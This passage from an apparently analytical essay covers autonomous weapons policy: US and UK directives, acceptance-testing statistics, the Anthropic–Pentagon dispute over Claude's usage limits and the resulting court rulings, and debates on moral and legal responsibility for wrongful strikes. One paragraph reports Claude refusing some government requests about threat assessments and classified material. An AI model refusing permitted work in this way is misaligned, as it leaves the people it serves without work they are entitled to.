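Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A refusal before development disrupts far less, because nobody has yet built a production line or planned operations around the weapon.

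Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised defences that protect bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

A Phalanx gun defending its ship would therefore not need senior approval, but the radar-hunting munition would, because it is an offensive weapon that searches for its own targets. The directive does not cover mines. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review. That limit is sensible, but testers have the least time to discover how a weapon fails when the need is urgent.

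Critics point to gaps in what the directive covers. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not apply to the CIA or the police. Human Rights Watch (2023) warns that the United States loses exclusive control over autonomous weapons once it transfers them abroad. A foreign buyer may apply a lower standard of judgement or none at all.

A Pentagon official described the 2023 revision of the directive as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech. The Department's website still carries that version. The defence law for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and the law for 2025 requires yearly reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Neither law gives Congress a veto, so the Pentagon can still relax its rules without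 a vote.

### Britain's rules for all military AI

The British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI, in November 2024. They cover all AI in defence, from office software to weapons, whereas the American directive covers autonomy in weapons whether or not it depends on AI. Project teams must define what a system is for and the conditions in which it may operate, assess its ethical risks and test it throughout its life. Each part of the ministry appoints senior officers responsible for AI, and riskier projects need higher-level approval.

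One advantage of JSP 936's breadth is that it applies to a program that recommends targets even if the program is not part of a weapon. The American directive does not cover such a program, although an operator may depend on it heavily. The American directive has the advantage for a simple autonomous weapon without AI, and it states its requirements for time, area and loss of control more precisely.

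In its 2022 policy, the British defence ministry calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons and says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous ones. The policy does not always require someone to supervise a weapon in real time, and gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles. In that case, British and American policy lead to much the same result. Both policies are internal rules that a later government can change.

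### Putting control into a purchase contract

A purchase contract can make a failure of control expensive for the supplier. An army buying the radar-hunting munition could delay the final payment until the munition has stayed within its boundary, responded to abort commands and safely broken off its attack when jammed. The army also has to decide how many recognition errors to allow.

Suppose the army adopts the same test as for retrained software, which requires no errors on 300 independent objects. Passing gives 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, but a very good recogniser with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would have a 26 per cent chance of failing. If the contract instead allows up to three errors on 775 objects, the army gets the same confidence and the good recogniser passes 99 per cent of the time, so its supplier should be willing to pay for the longer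 test.

Allowing retries can undo this protection. A recogniser with an error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing either test. If the supplier may submit it ten times, with new objects each time, the recogniser has about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once. The contract should therefore count failed attempts as evidence, and the army should withhold the test images from the supplier so that it cannot train on them.

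### Anthropic's two limits

Suppliers can also set conditions for their customers. The best-known case is a dispute between Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of it.

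American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The contract terms allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

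On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused two days later. He agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

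On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to dictate to the armed forces. They gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude.

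### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon made its formal designation under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation |
| Claim of retaliation for speech | Accepted | Rejected |
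| Decision | Judge struck down the designation, 27 August 2026 | Judges upheld the designation 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. In August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the company had not had a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that it did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

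In April the appeal judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that they weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his authority. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority read "manipulate" broadly enough to cover arranging or controlling how a system operates, so Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that this stretched the word beyond what Congress intended, as PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports.

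The different statutes explain much of the disagreement, because a company can restrict how customers use its software without being a saboteur. They do not explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. The Washington majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms. Lin gave more weight to the officials' public statements and to a Pentagon memorandum that described the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk. The measures before her were also broader. They included a ban on all business with military contractors, which is hard to explain by a disagreement over the terms for Claude.

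The designation under § 4713 remains in force as of late November 2026. Anthropic asked the full appeal court in October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

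### Whether Anthropic could control Claude in use

The Pentagon warned in its memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Lin found no evidence for this. Once the Pentagon has installed a version of Claude, Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. The two limits were contractual promises that the company had no technical means to enforce.

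A supplier's training may also make a model refuse some requests. PJ Media reports that the record in the Washington case described Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Such refusals are a more serious practical worry, because a commander may need an answer quickly. But this is a reliability problem, which the Pentagon can measure by giving each new version realistic tasks before approving it. Deleting the two limits from the contract would not change how an installed model responds.

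At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their point supports both the government's reluctance to depend on Claude and Anthropic's claim that nobody should yet let Claude choose whom to kill.

### May a supplier refuse a lawful use?

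The first argument for Anthropic is that the company that trains a model has seen it fail in ways that a buyer may not have. A crane maker can refuse to certify a crane for loads it cannot safely lift, and nobody regards this as a veto over construction. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth told him that many others had raised no such concerns. If Hegseth was right, the refusal deprived the government of one product but did not change its decision about autonomous weapons.

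The case for the government is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not a company's executives. If one supplier may forbid autonomous weapons, another may forbid the use of its software against a particular country, and commanders would then have to check their plans against many private policies. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on. The crane comparison is also imperfect, because an army in an emergency can overload its own crane at its own risk, whereas using Claude in a weapon would have broken a contract.

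The government's argument is strongest when a supplier can intervene during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. A crew with ten seconds to stop a missile would have no time for such a call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms, and Amodei said the company had never tried to limit particular operations. A limit that both sides know before deployment causes much less trouble, because planners can choose a different tool.

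A supplier's refusal has more force when the military depends on its product. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a Freedom Bunker repost that cites CNBC, reports that the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. This makes it harder to believe that officials thought Claude was dangerous, but it also shows that they could not replace it immediately. Michael said on 20 November that the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two that remained in dispute in the court's account.

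Anthropic's reliability argument is weaker as a case for a permanent rule. If a later model passed the realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires, unreliability would no longer be a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and no test result could settle that objection. A company may decline business for moral reasons, but on moral questions it has no expertise that the government lacks.

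"All lawful uses" is a looser standard than it may sound, because states dispute what the law requires of autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can revise or waive much of its own directive. A contract term may be the only limit the Pentagon cannot change alone. That is why people who do not trust the government to restrain itself value such a term, and why officials who believe the decision belongs to them object to it.

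### Other suppliers' terms

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the Pentagon may use its models for all lawful purposes except to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. That exception may rarely apply, since Directive 3000.09 requires people to exercise "human judgment" rather than the stricter "control". OpenAI said its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change of policy would not loosen the restriction.

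OpenAI also cited practical safeguards, saying that its models run in data centres under its own safety systems and that it would not install them on weapons. This limits their use in a munition that must work under jamming, because the munition could not reach the data centres. It does less to limit their use in a drone with a good link, or in software that selects targets from a headquarters. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memorandum that the court order quotes, though he was writing about a direct competitor.

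After employees protested against its work on Project Maven, Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge in February 2025. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots and to review customers' intended uses where possible. A robot maker can refuse to repair or update a machine that a customer has armed, but a company that lets anyone download its AI model has no similar leverage over a customer who ignores its terms.

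## Whether anyone is morally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does

If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame. They call this a responsibility gap. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes an important kind of gap that meets three conditions: something that can act but cannot bear moral responsibility does harm, nobody is responsible for the harm, and a person who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A landslide that buries a village does not leave this kind of gap, because a landslide does not act.

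### Learning machines and lost control

Matthias began the debate with civilian machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An operating manual passes responsibility from a product's maker to its user because it describes what the product will do. For example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

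Matthias argues that a machine that learns in use fits neither case. He imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each type of ground was to cross and plans its route accordingly. The rover drives into a hole. Nobody on Earth sent it there, and the programmers wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. Learning by trial and error makes some mistakes unavoidable, so the designers must permit them if the machine is to improve. Matthias does not think people will give up such machines, so he expects the responsibility gap to widen.

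The argument is weaker for a weapon whose engineers freeze its software before launch, because testers can measure how often that version errs. Matthias anticipates this reply and says that knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against a mistake. But people rarely have such a guarantee. A driver cannot be certain that the brakes will work, yet is still responsible for driving fast past a school.

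### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, controlled by advanced AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has recognised that they are surrendering, but kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

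1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When a highly autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are its programmers, its commander and the machine.
3. The programmers are not responsible, because they could not predict or control what it chose.
4. The commander is not responsible, because the order did not determine what it chose.
5. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish it.
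6. Armies may therefore not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. If nobody takes responsibility for killing enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. Prosecuting war crimes would also become impossible. He accepts that nobody will be responsible for some accidents in war. He objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines already do.

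Sparrow would blame the programmers for negligence, but if they warned the army about a fault, whoever used the weapon despite the warning is responsible. If the weapon learns from experience, it may do things that nobody, including the programmers, could have known to warn about. Blaming the programmers would then be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

Sparrow thinks a commander lacks control over a weapon that really makes its own decisions. He concedes that officers who fire long-range artillery are responsible for stray shells, because they accept that risk when they fire. He says the same of existing autonomous weapons, which would include something like the hypothetical radar-hunting munition. But he thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a machine makes its own decisions. He thinks such a machine is more like a child soldier, who makes choices that commanders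 do not control but is too young to be fully responsible for them.

That comparison also creates a problem for him. When a commander sends children into battle, people usually consider the fact that nobody could control them to be part of what the commander did wrong, not an excuse.

The machine cannot be blamed. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow argues that this is punishment only if the machine can suffer in a way that people take seriously. A machine that could suffer in that way would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier. That would remove the main reason for building it.

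In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Robillard objects that it is incoherent for Sparrow to treat the weapon as making genuine decisions but bearing no responsibility for them. Robillard thinks that either the machine is a real agent, and so is responsible, or its "decisions" are really those of the people who built and deployed it. Child soldiers show that an agent can make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. But a child has purposes that the commander did not supply, and it is doubtful that an image-recognition system does.

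### Blame and other kinds of responsibility

People who ask who is responsible for a death may want someone to blame, an explanation, compensation or an assurance that it will not happen again. One of these may be appropriate when the others are not. Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, although everyone knows the attempt is risky. The climber and a ranger die. The commander must explain the decision to the families and perhaps apologise, but deserves no blame if the decision was reasonable. Philosophers call this duty to explain answerability.

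Compensation does not require blame either. Danaher points out in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that rules can make someone pay for harm without proof of fault, and that a public insurance fund could pay instead. Whether victims of war can enforce a duty to compensate them is a legal question, but it is morally reasonable to expect the state that used the weapon to pay, because it took the risk for its own benefit.

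The duty to prevent a repetition concerns future strikes, so it can fall on people who had nothing to do with the first one. A general who learns of a fault can stop all flights that afternoon. If the general does nothing and the fault causes more deaths, the general is to blame for them.

People deserve blame only if they did something wrong. If everyone involved acted carefully, a state can still appoint someone to explain what happened, pay compensation and fix the fault, but it cannot make anyone deserve blame.

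### Whether commanders keep enough control

Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if the commander gave a certain order and would not occur otherwise. By this definition, a commander who sends a drone to patrol a region does not control whether it bombs a particular truck, but does control whether the drone is there at all, and so whether people in the region face the risk of being bombed by it.

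He compares this with a killer who has two captives and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would deny that someone is responsible for the death. Commanders usually have better intentions than the killer, but the rescue example suggests that people with good intentions must still answer for the risks they take.

This is a good reply to the claim that commanders have no control at all, but the control is limited. The outcome that Himmelreich's commander controls includes the possibility that the drone attacks nothing, so the commander controls little more than whether it takes off. That is enough to require an explanation for the launch. Himmelreich leaves open when the commander also deserves blame, and how unlikely a disaster can be and still count as part of the risk the commander accepted.

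He considers the objection that the commander could not have known what would happen. He answers that anyone can foresee that a weapon might hit the wrong target, and that armies will measure how often it does. This answer holds for a well-tested munition but is less convincing for a weapon used in surroundings unlike those in its tests, because the commander may know that it can fail without knowing how often.

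### Sharing responsibility, and deaths without blame

The commander is rarely the only person involved. Engineers choose the training images, testers record the errors, officials approve the purchase, and planners set the search area. Each may have done something wrong, and finding that one of them is to blame does not excuse the others. A tester who hid a fault is no less guilty because an officer also ignored a warning.

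Sharing responsibility among several people does not remove every gap in responsibility. Suppose that four teams each leave a small error for the next team to catch, as is normal in their field, and together the errors cause a wrongful strike. Nobody on these teams has done anything bad enough to be blamed for the deaths. The people who run the organisation can still be to blame if they could have noticed that every team was relying on another's checks.

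Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies, so it need not fail whenever a familiar kind of blame does not fit. In *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), he explores how people might hold machines responsible. Tigard is right that other responses to harm can remain when one is lost. But correcting or withdrawing a machine is an odd way to hold it responsible, and a bereaved family might reasonably consider it only maintenance.

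Another reply is that war already involves deaths for which nobody is to blame. A shell with a hidden defect may fall short and kill a farmer, even though the factory and the gunners took every reasonable care. Sparrow can accept this case, since he objects only to weapons that typically cause such deaths. But his argument then depends on what proportion of the deaths a weapon causes are of this kind, which can lead to strange conclusions.

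In the earlier example, the weapon strikes 10 wrong targets where troops would strike 20. If someone would be to blame for 15 of the troops' wrong strikes but only 2 of the weapon's, using the weapon halves the number of wrong strikes but raises the share for which no one is to blame from 25 to 80 per cent. If only that share mattered, the army should send the troops and accept ten more wrong strikes. Simpson and Müller avoid this conclusion by denying that respect requires individual responsibility for every person killed in war.

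### Blame that falls on the nearest person

Even if no one deserves blame for what an autonomous weapon does, people may still blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, even if the operator had little control over the system.

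Her main examples are civilian. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, but managers had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

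In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's own emergency braking did not work in self-driving mode. The driver may have been watching her phone, so there was some basis for blaming her, but she was only part of the cause. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

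Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. When the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame just after a well-publicised accident. A military operator may be similarly exposed if journalists learn who approved a strike months before anyone releases the test results.

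Danaher suggests that people look for a culprit so quickly because they want to punish wrongdoers in proportion to what they deserve, a desire he supports with psychological research. He argues that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it, which he calls a retribution gap. He discusses everyday robots and sets military cases aside, but the desire for retribution is hardly weaker in war.

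*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies that people should not trust the intuitions behind this desire. If that is right, nobody needs to fill the gap by finding someone to punish. But an angry public may still demand a culprit, and scapegoating an operator would hide the faults that caused the deaths.

### Two strikes on a bus

Suppose the radar-hunting munition, fitted with an imaging sensor, destroys a civilian bus and kills all 40 passengers. Whether anyone is to blame depends on what people knew, or should have known, before the launch.

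In the foreseeable case, tests have shown that the recogniser mistakes 1 in 50 buses with loaded roof racks for radar vehicles. The officer has read this in the manual and knows that a road used by such buses crosses the search area, but launches without checking the traffic. If the munition examines ten of these buses before it finds a radar, and its errors are independent, the chance that it attacks one of them is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The expected toll is about seven passengers.

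In the unforeseeable case, engineers have corrected that fault and tested the new version on 3,000 independent buses without an error. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The officer has confirmed that only one bus will pass during the search. Before launch, the expected toll at an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is 0.04 passengers. The munition attacks the bus because a fresh repair to its roof, seen in low evening sun, looks like an antenna. The testers had no reason to try that combination.

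| Kind of responsibility | Foreseeable error | Unforeseeable error |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | The officer, and any superior who knowingly approved the risk | Nobody, if testing and planning were careful |
| Answerability | The officer for the launch, and the army for choosing the weapon | The same |
| Compensation | The state that used the munition | The same |
| Preventing a repetition | Commanders must enforce the manual's warning | Commanders must stop flights until engineers find the cause |

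There is no responsibility gap when the harm was foreseeable. The officer knowingly exposed the bus passengers to a serious and avoidable risk, even without choosing to hit the bus. If someone had removed the warning from the manual, that person would bear much of the blame instead. The engineers did their job by reporting the fault, but they may share the blame if they could easily have fixed it.

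The unforeseeable case does leave a gap in blame under Himmelreich's definition. A soldier who saw the bus clearly and fired at it would normally be to blame, because people recognise buses easily. The munition made an error that no careful soldier would have made, but a munition cannot be careless. Sparrow would object that someone should be to blame. Yet if everyone took proper care and the radar was important enough to justify the remaining risk, it seems right that no one is. The passengers' families still deserve an explanation, an apology and compensation.

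The strike makes similar errors foreseeable. If the army keeps flying the same software over roads, whoever allowed it will be to blame for the next one. To prevent another error, however, engineers need to know what the munition detected. The explosion destroys its memory, so it must transmit its images before impact, which it cannot do if the enemy has jammed the link. The army may then never find the cause, and a careful commander would have to restrict the munition to areas without traffic.

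### A ban or responsibility assigned in advance

Sparrow ends with a dilemma. If nobody is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, using it is unfair to the people it kills. If the army simply holds the commander responsible, it may punish someone for something they could not control.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high rank could agree beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. This works for some kinds of responsibility, since a general can promise to explain a strike, apologise for it and resign. But a promise cannot make the general guilty of a mistake that nobody could have avoided, just as a minister who resigns over a subordinate's crime does not become a criminal. And a junior officer whose superiors order the launch has not freely accepted responsibility.

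It would be better to assign duties in advance. One person must report test errors, another must pass them on to users, the launching officer must check the area, and a senior commander must stop flights after an unexplained strike. Anyone who fails in such a duty is at fault, and so may be to blame for a death that would otherwise have looked like bad luck. Each person also needs the power to do the job, including the right to refuse a launch, because otherwise they would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

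Clear duties would also address the danger that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers this the most urgent danger.

The responsibility gap is a weak argument for banning all autonomous weapons, because it hardly applies to well-tested ones. It is also a weaker argument than it seems against very unpredictable ones. An officer who releases a weapon near a town without any idea how often it errs is reckless, and therefore to blame for the deaths it causes. The launch should be forbidden because it endangers the town, not because no one would be to blame. The same launch might be acceptable over an uninhabited area. Miller, a philosopher who has examined weapons that keep learning, similarly argues that their unpredictability does not always rule out using them under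 restricted conditions.

Sparrow's argument has more force if software also decides when and where to launch, because Himmelreich's reply applies only to commanders who have a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon. If a planning system could send munitions under a general authorisation, there might be no officer who decided on a particular launch and could explain it. Someone would have signed the authorisation, but perhaps years earlier, before anyone knew who the enemy would be or which roads buses would use.

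## Who can be held legally accountable

A criminal court may be unable to convict the officer whose munition destroyed the bus, even if the officer deserves blame for the deaths, because a conviction requires a defined crime and a guilty state of mind. Other courts decide whether a state broke a rule or a company sold a defective product. In the foreseeable version of the strike, the officer accepted an 18 per cent chance of hitting a bus. In the unforeseeable version, everyone took proper care, but the munition misclassified a fresh roof repair as an antenna.

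### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The closest crime to the bus strike is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. Article 30 of the Statute requires both intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different test. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

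The officer did not mean to hit a bus, so a prosecutor would have to rely on awareness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that ICC judges in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, required something close to certainty and declined to extend liability to people who only foresee and accept a risk. The court has set no figure, but if 99 per cent were enough, the munition would have to examine about 228 buses with loaded roof racks before finding a radar, rather than the ten the officer expected. This assumes a 2 per cent chance of hitting each bus, since 1 − 0.98²²⁸ is about 0.99.

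Additional Protocol I requires only that a person act "wilfully", which the ICRC's commentary interprets to include recklessness, or accepting that a result may happen without being certain of it. That describes the officer in the foreseeable case. A national court that applied the Protocol's standard might therefore convict someone the ICC would acquit.

Bo (2022) notes in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an autonomous weapon is more likely to cause an indiscriminate attack than a deliberate attack on civilians, but that neither treaty makes every indiscriminate attack a separate war crime. International judges have instead treated such attacks as attacks on civilians. In Martić's case they could infer intent because his rockets were almost bound to kill civilians in Zagreb, but an 18 per cent chance does not support that inference.

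If a general approves 25 launches like the officer's, the munitions would together examine 250 buses, and the chance of hitting at least one is over 99 per cent. A prosecutor could argue that the general knew the campaign would kill civilians, although each officer accepted a much smaller risk. The defence could reply that the crime concerns a particular attack, and that nobody knew which launch would hit a bus.

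Bo (2021), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, favours lowering the standard for criminal liability to recklessness, but concludes that most cases of people working with military AI would not meet even that standard. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and an operator who trusts a machine too much may never consider that its target could be a civilian bus.

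*Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (Vuletić, 2025) proposes a new crime of negligent deployment of autonomous weapons, which could apply to an officer who deploys a weapon without reading a warning in its manual. Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime because convicting people for a machine's unpredictable actions would be unjust, and because the change could undermine support for international criminal law. Her first objection is convincing if a weapon strikes a bus and no one could have foreseen it, but not if the officer could easily have read the warning.

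National law can already go further than international law in punishing negligence. Crootof cites a 1979 American military ruling, *United States v. Kick*, which recognised that the armed forces have a special need to punish killing by simple negligence. The officer's own army could bring such a charge, but the victims' families would have to rely on the army to do so.

Fighters who do not belong to a regular army may face ordinary murder charges. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, which killed 298 people. The men had probably meant to hit a military aircraft, but the court did not accept this as a defence. Soldiers in a regular army are immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, so a similar mistake by one of them would raise different legal questions.

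### Failing to stop the munition

If an operator sees the bus on the munition's camera feed but does not press abort, a prosecutor would have to show that this failure to act could be a war crime. Many national laws treat an omission like an act if the person had a duty to prevent the harm, and Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from such failures. The Rome Statute is less clear because its drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and Bo notes that scholars disagree about the deletion's effect.

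The operator would also need a duty to act and the ability to do so. Bo argues that IHL's duty to call off an unlawful attack can apply to someone supervising an autonomous weapon. The ability to act depends on timing. In the earlier example, an abort took 12 seconds, so an operator who saw the bus 18 seconds before impact could have stopped the attack, but one who saw it eight seconds before could not.

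Bo (2023), in *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that, in at least some likely cases, people can be criminally liable for failing to stop an attack only if they were able to supervise it, intervene and stop it. This gives armies a perverse incentive to leave out abort links, because an operator without one cannot commit a crime by failing to use it. Bo therefore wants a treaty to require human control. The Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law* adds that she wants the treaty to place duties on individuals and ensure that they can carry them out. Without such a treaty, a prosecutor could still charge the officer who launched the munition, but would again have to prove intent and knowledge.

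### Why command responsibility fits badly

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes committed by forces under their effective command and control. It applies if the crimes resulted from a commander's failure to control the forces properly, and the commander knew or should have known about the crimes but failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

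Lawyers developed the doctrine of command responsibility for human subordinates. In 1946 the US Supreme Court let stand the conviction of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines, although no direct evidence linked him to their crimes. Later tribunals rejected such strict liability but still assumed that a subordinate had committed a crime.

Crootof gives three reasons why the doctrine of command responsibility does not suit autonomous weapons. A weapon has no intent, so it cannot commit a crime. The commander cannot punish it and may be unable to prevent what it does. The commander may also have had no warning. The Yugoslav tribunal (ICTY) required the commander to have had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. The ICC's "should have known" test is broader, but it still requires a subordinate to have committed a crime.

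In the bus case, that subordinate could be the officer. If the officer's launch was a crime, a commander who should have known about it and did nothing may be responsible too. But if the ICC would acquit the officer because an 18 per cent risk does not amount to knowledge, the commander would not be responsible under Article 28 either, because there would be no underlying crime. A commander who orders the use of a weapon that cannot distinguish lawful from unlawful targets in a city can be directly liable, without any need to prove command responsibility.

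### Developers and the time before a war

McFarland and McCormack (2014), in *Mind the Gap*, ask whether developers can be liable for war crimes. A war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it, which makes timing a serious obstacle. An engineer may finish target-recognition software years before the war in which an error in it leads a weapon to hit a bus, and a mistake made in peacetime is hard to describe as conduct in an armed conflict.

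Timing matters less if the engineer helped someone else commit a crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose company had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because he knew how the camp was using it. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers people who provide the means for a crime, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. An engineer who secretly programmed the recogniser to attack buses could meet that test. An engineer who hid the 1-in-50 error to win a contract probably would not, because the purpose was to sell munitions. National laws on fraud or negligent killing would suit that case better.

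Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) raises the practical difficulty that operators, programmers and manufacturers would try to blame one another. Crootof replies that courts often resolve such disputes. Her reply is convincing if records show who knew what, but not if each person made only a small mistake and nobody acted with criminal intent.

### The state that used the munition

A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaks one of its international obligations. The claimant does not have to prove that any individual committed a crime. In the foreseeable case, the officer launched without taking the feasible precaution of checking the traffic. If that failure breached IHL, the state would owe reparation even if a court acquitted the officer or nobody discovered who gave the order.

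In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta examines theories that treat a strike by an intelligent weapon as the weapon's own act. Crootof would still attribute the strike to the state that fielded the weapon, whether one compares the weapon to a missile or to a soldier. This seems right, because a state should not escape responsibility by using software instead of troops.

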